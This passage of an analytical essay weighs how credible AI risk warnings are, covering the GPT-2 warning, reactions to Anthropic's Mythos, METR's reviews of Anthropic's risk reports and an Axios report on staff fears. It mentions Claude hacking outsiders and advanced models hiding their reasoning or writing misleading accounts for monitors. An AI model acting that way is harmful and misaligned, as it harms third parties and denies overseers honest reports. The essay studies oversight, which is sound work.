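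An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether the GPT-2 warning made later warnings less credible. Researchers could give everyone the same warning about a new model, first reminding a random half of them about GPT-2, and then ask how much they believed it. Detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share who believed the warning would take about 385 people in each group. The study would measure the effect of the reminder, but it could not show how many people remember GPT-2 without one, and probably few outside the field do.

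Institutions' responses in 2026 are indirect evidence, mostly against the claim that the GPT-2 warning made later warnings less credible. Large technology companies and a bank joined Anthropic's programme, US officials discussed the model with the company, and the British government tested it. Marcus himself described a world in a panic and hushed meetings in Washington.

Ottenheimer complains that experts at the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, were too trusting. In a June 2026 report on AI and cybersecurity, the Academies plotted the 83.1% score that Anthropic had reported for Mythos on CyberGym, a test of reproducing known software flaws. Ottenheimer says they attributed the score to a 2025 paper, which cannot have contained results for a model announced in 2026. His claim that the score is "proven false" goes too far, because the detection results he cites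 come from a different test.

This evidence is limited because companies may have joined for the free credits, and officials have to look into a serious warning even when they doubt it. Both might also have reacted faster if OpenAI had never given the GPT-2 warning. But people clearly did not ignore the warning about Mythos, so any damage the GPT-2 warning did to the credibility of later ones was too small to prevent a large response.

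If trust in Anthropic has fallen, GPT-2 is only one of several possible causes. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists Calvin's complaints about the company's recent conduct. Anthropic dropped a commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were acceptable. It also told Congress in a letter that incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, and later retreated from that letter. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter better and defended the change to its commitments as necessary flexibility. The dropped commitment and the disputed letter are more likely to hurt Anthropic's credibility in 2026 than a warning its founders gave at another company seven years earlier.

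### What an outside reader of secret evidence can settle

When evidence is too sensitive to publish, a developer can show it to an outsider, who then reports whether it supports the developer's claims. METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI models, has done this for Anthropic several times.

In August 2026 Anthropic published its *Risk Report* (2026) with some passages removed. In one section, the company argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning by pursuing aims their developer did not intend. METR read the internal version, and its findings appeared in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

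Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk was low. But they attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and less to the company's safeguards or training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

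Only someone with access to the withheld material could have made that last point. A reader in METR's position can compare the two versions, judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion, and tell the public whether the omissions make the company look better. Nobody did this for GPT-2 in February 2019, when an outsider could have examined OpenAI's private tests and reported whether the results were alarming.

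However, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the report, in what they called a relatively lightweight review. They would not have known if Anthropic had left an incident out of both versions. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication. It removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes after hearing its comments, but the public has to take METR's word for this.

More access does not always produce more public knowledge. METR saw extensive internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and say which kinds of evidence were missing. It also warned that much of the redacted material had several plausible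 interpretations, so even someone who had seen all of it would have remained uncertain.

Commercial secrecy is harder to accept than secrecy about software flaws. The reason for hiding a flaw disappears once a maintainer has repaired it, and Anthropic had set itself a deadline. A commercial secret has no natural end date, and the company decides what counts as one.

METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its conclusion. After reviewing the August edition in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

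Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. These are good reasons not to treat METR as a regulator, but weaker reasons to dismiss its findings, since a captured reviewer would be unlikely to publish that its host's monitoring looked worse from the inside.

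### Warnings from the laboratories' own staff

The most recent warning came from a news report rather than a company. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees wanted the companies to keep such models for their own use, and others wanted them to stop training new ones.

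These employees worried that the models themselves were becoming difficult or impossible to control, whereas OpenAI's concern in 2019 was what other people would do with GPT-2. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading account of it for the people monitoring them. Withholding a model does little about this, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

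The report is hard to explain as marketing. Employees who tell a journalist that they fear their executives will choose profit over safety are not helping sell the product, even if the headline makes it sound impressive. In the earlier example's terms, f is lower for such a warning than for a company's press release.

But the sources are anonymous, and Mills gives no test results or incident records that outsiders can examine. If the two dozen people are all reacting to the same few internal tests, their accounts are not independent evidence. Outsiders have better evidence that the unreleased models are powerful, because an Anthropic mathematician used one of them to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which other mathematicians can check. But a proof cannot show whether the model is under control. To show that, the companies would have to let someone like METR see the tests that frightened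 their staff and publish its findings.
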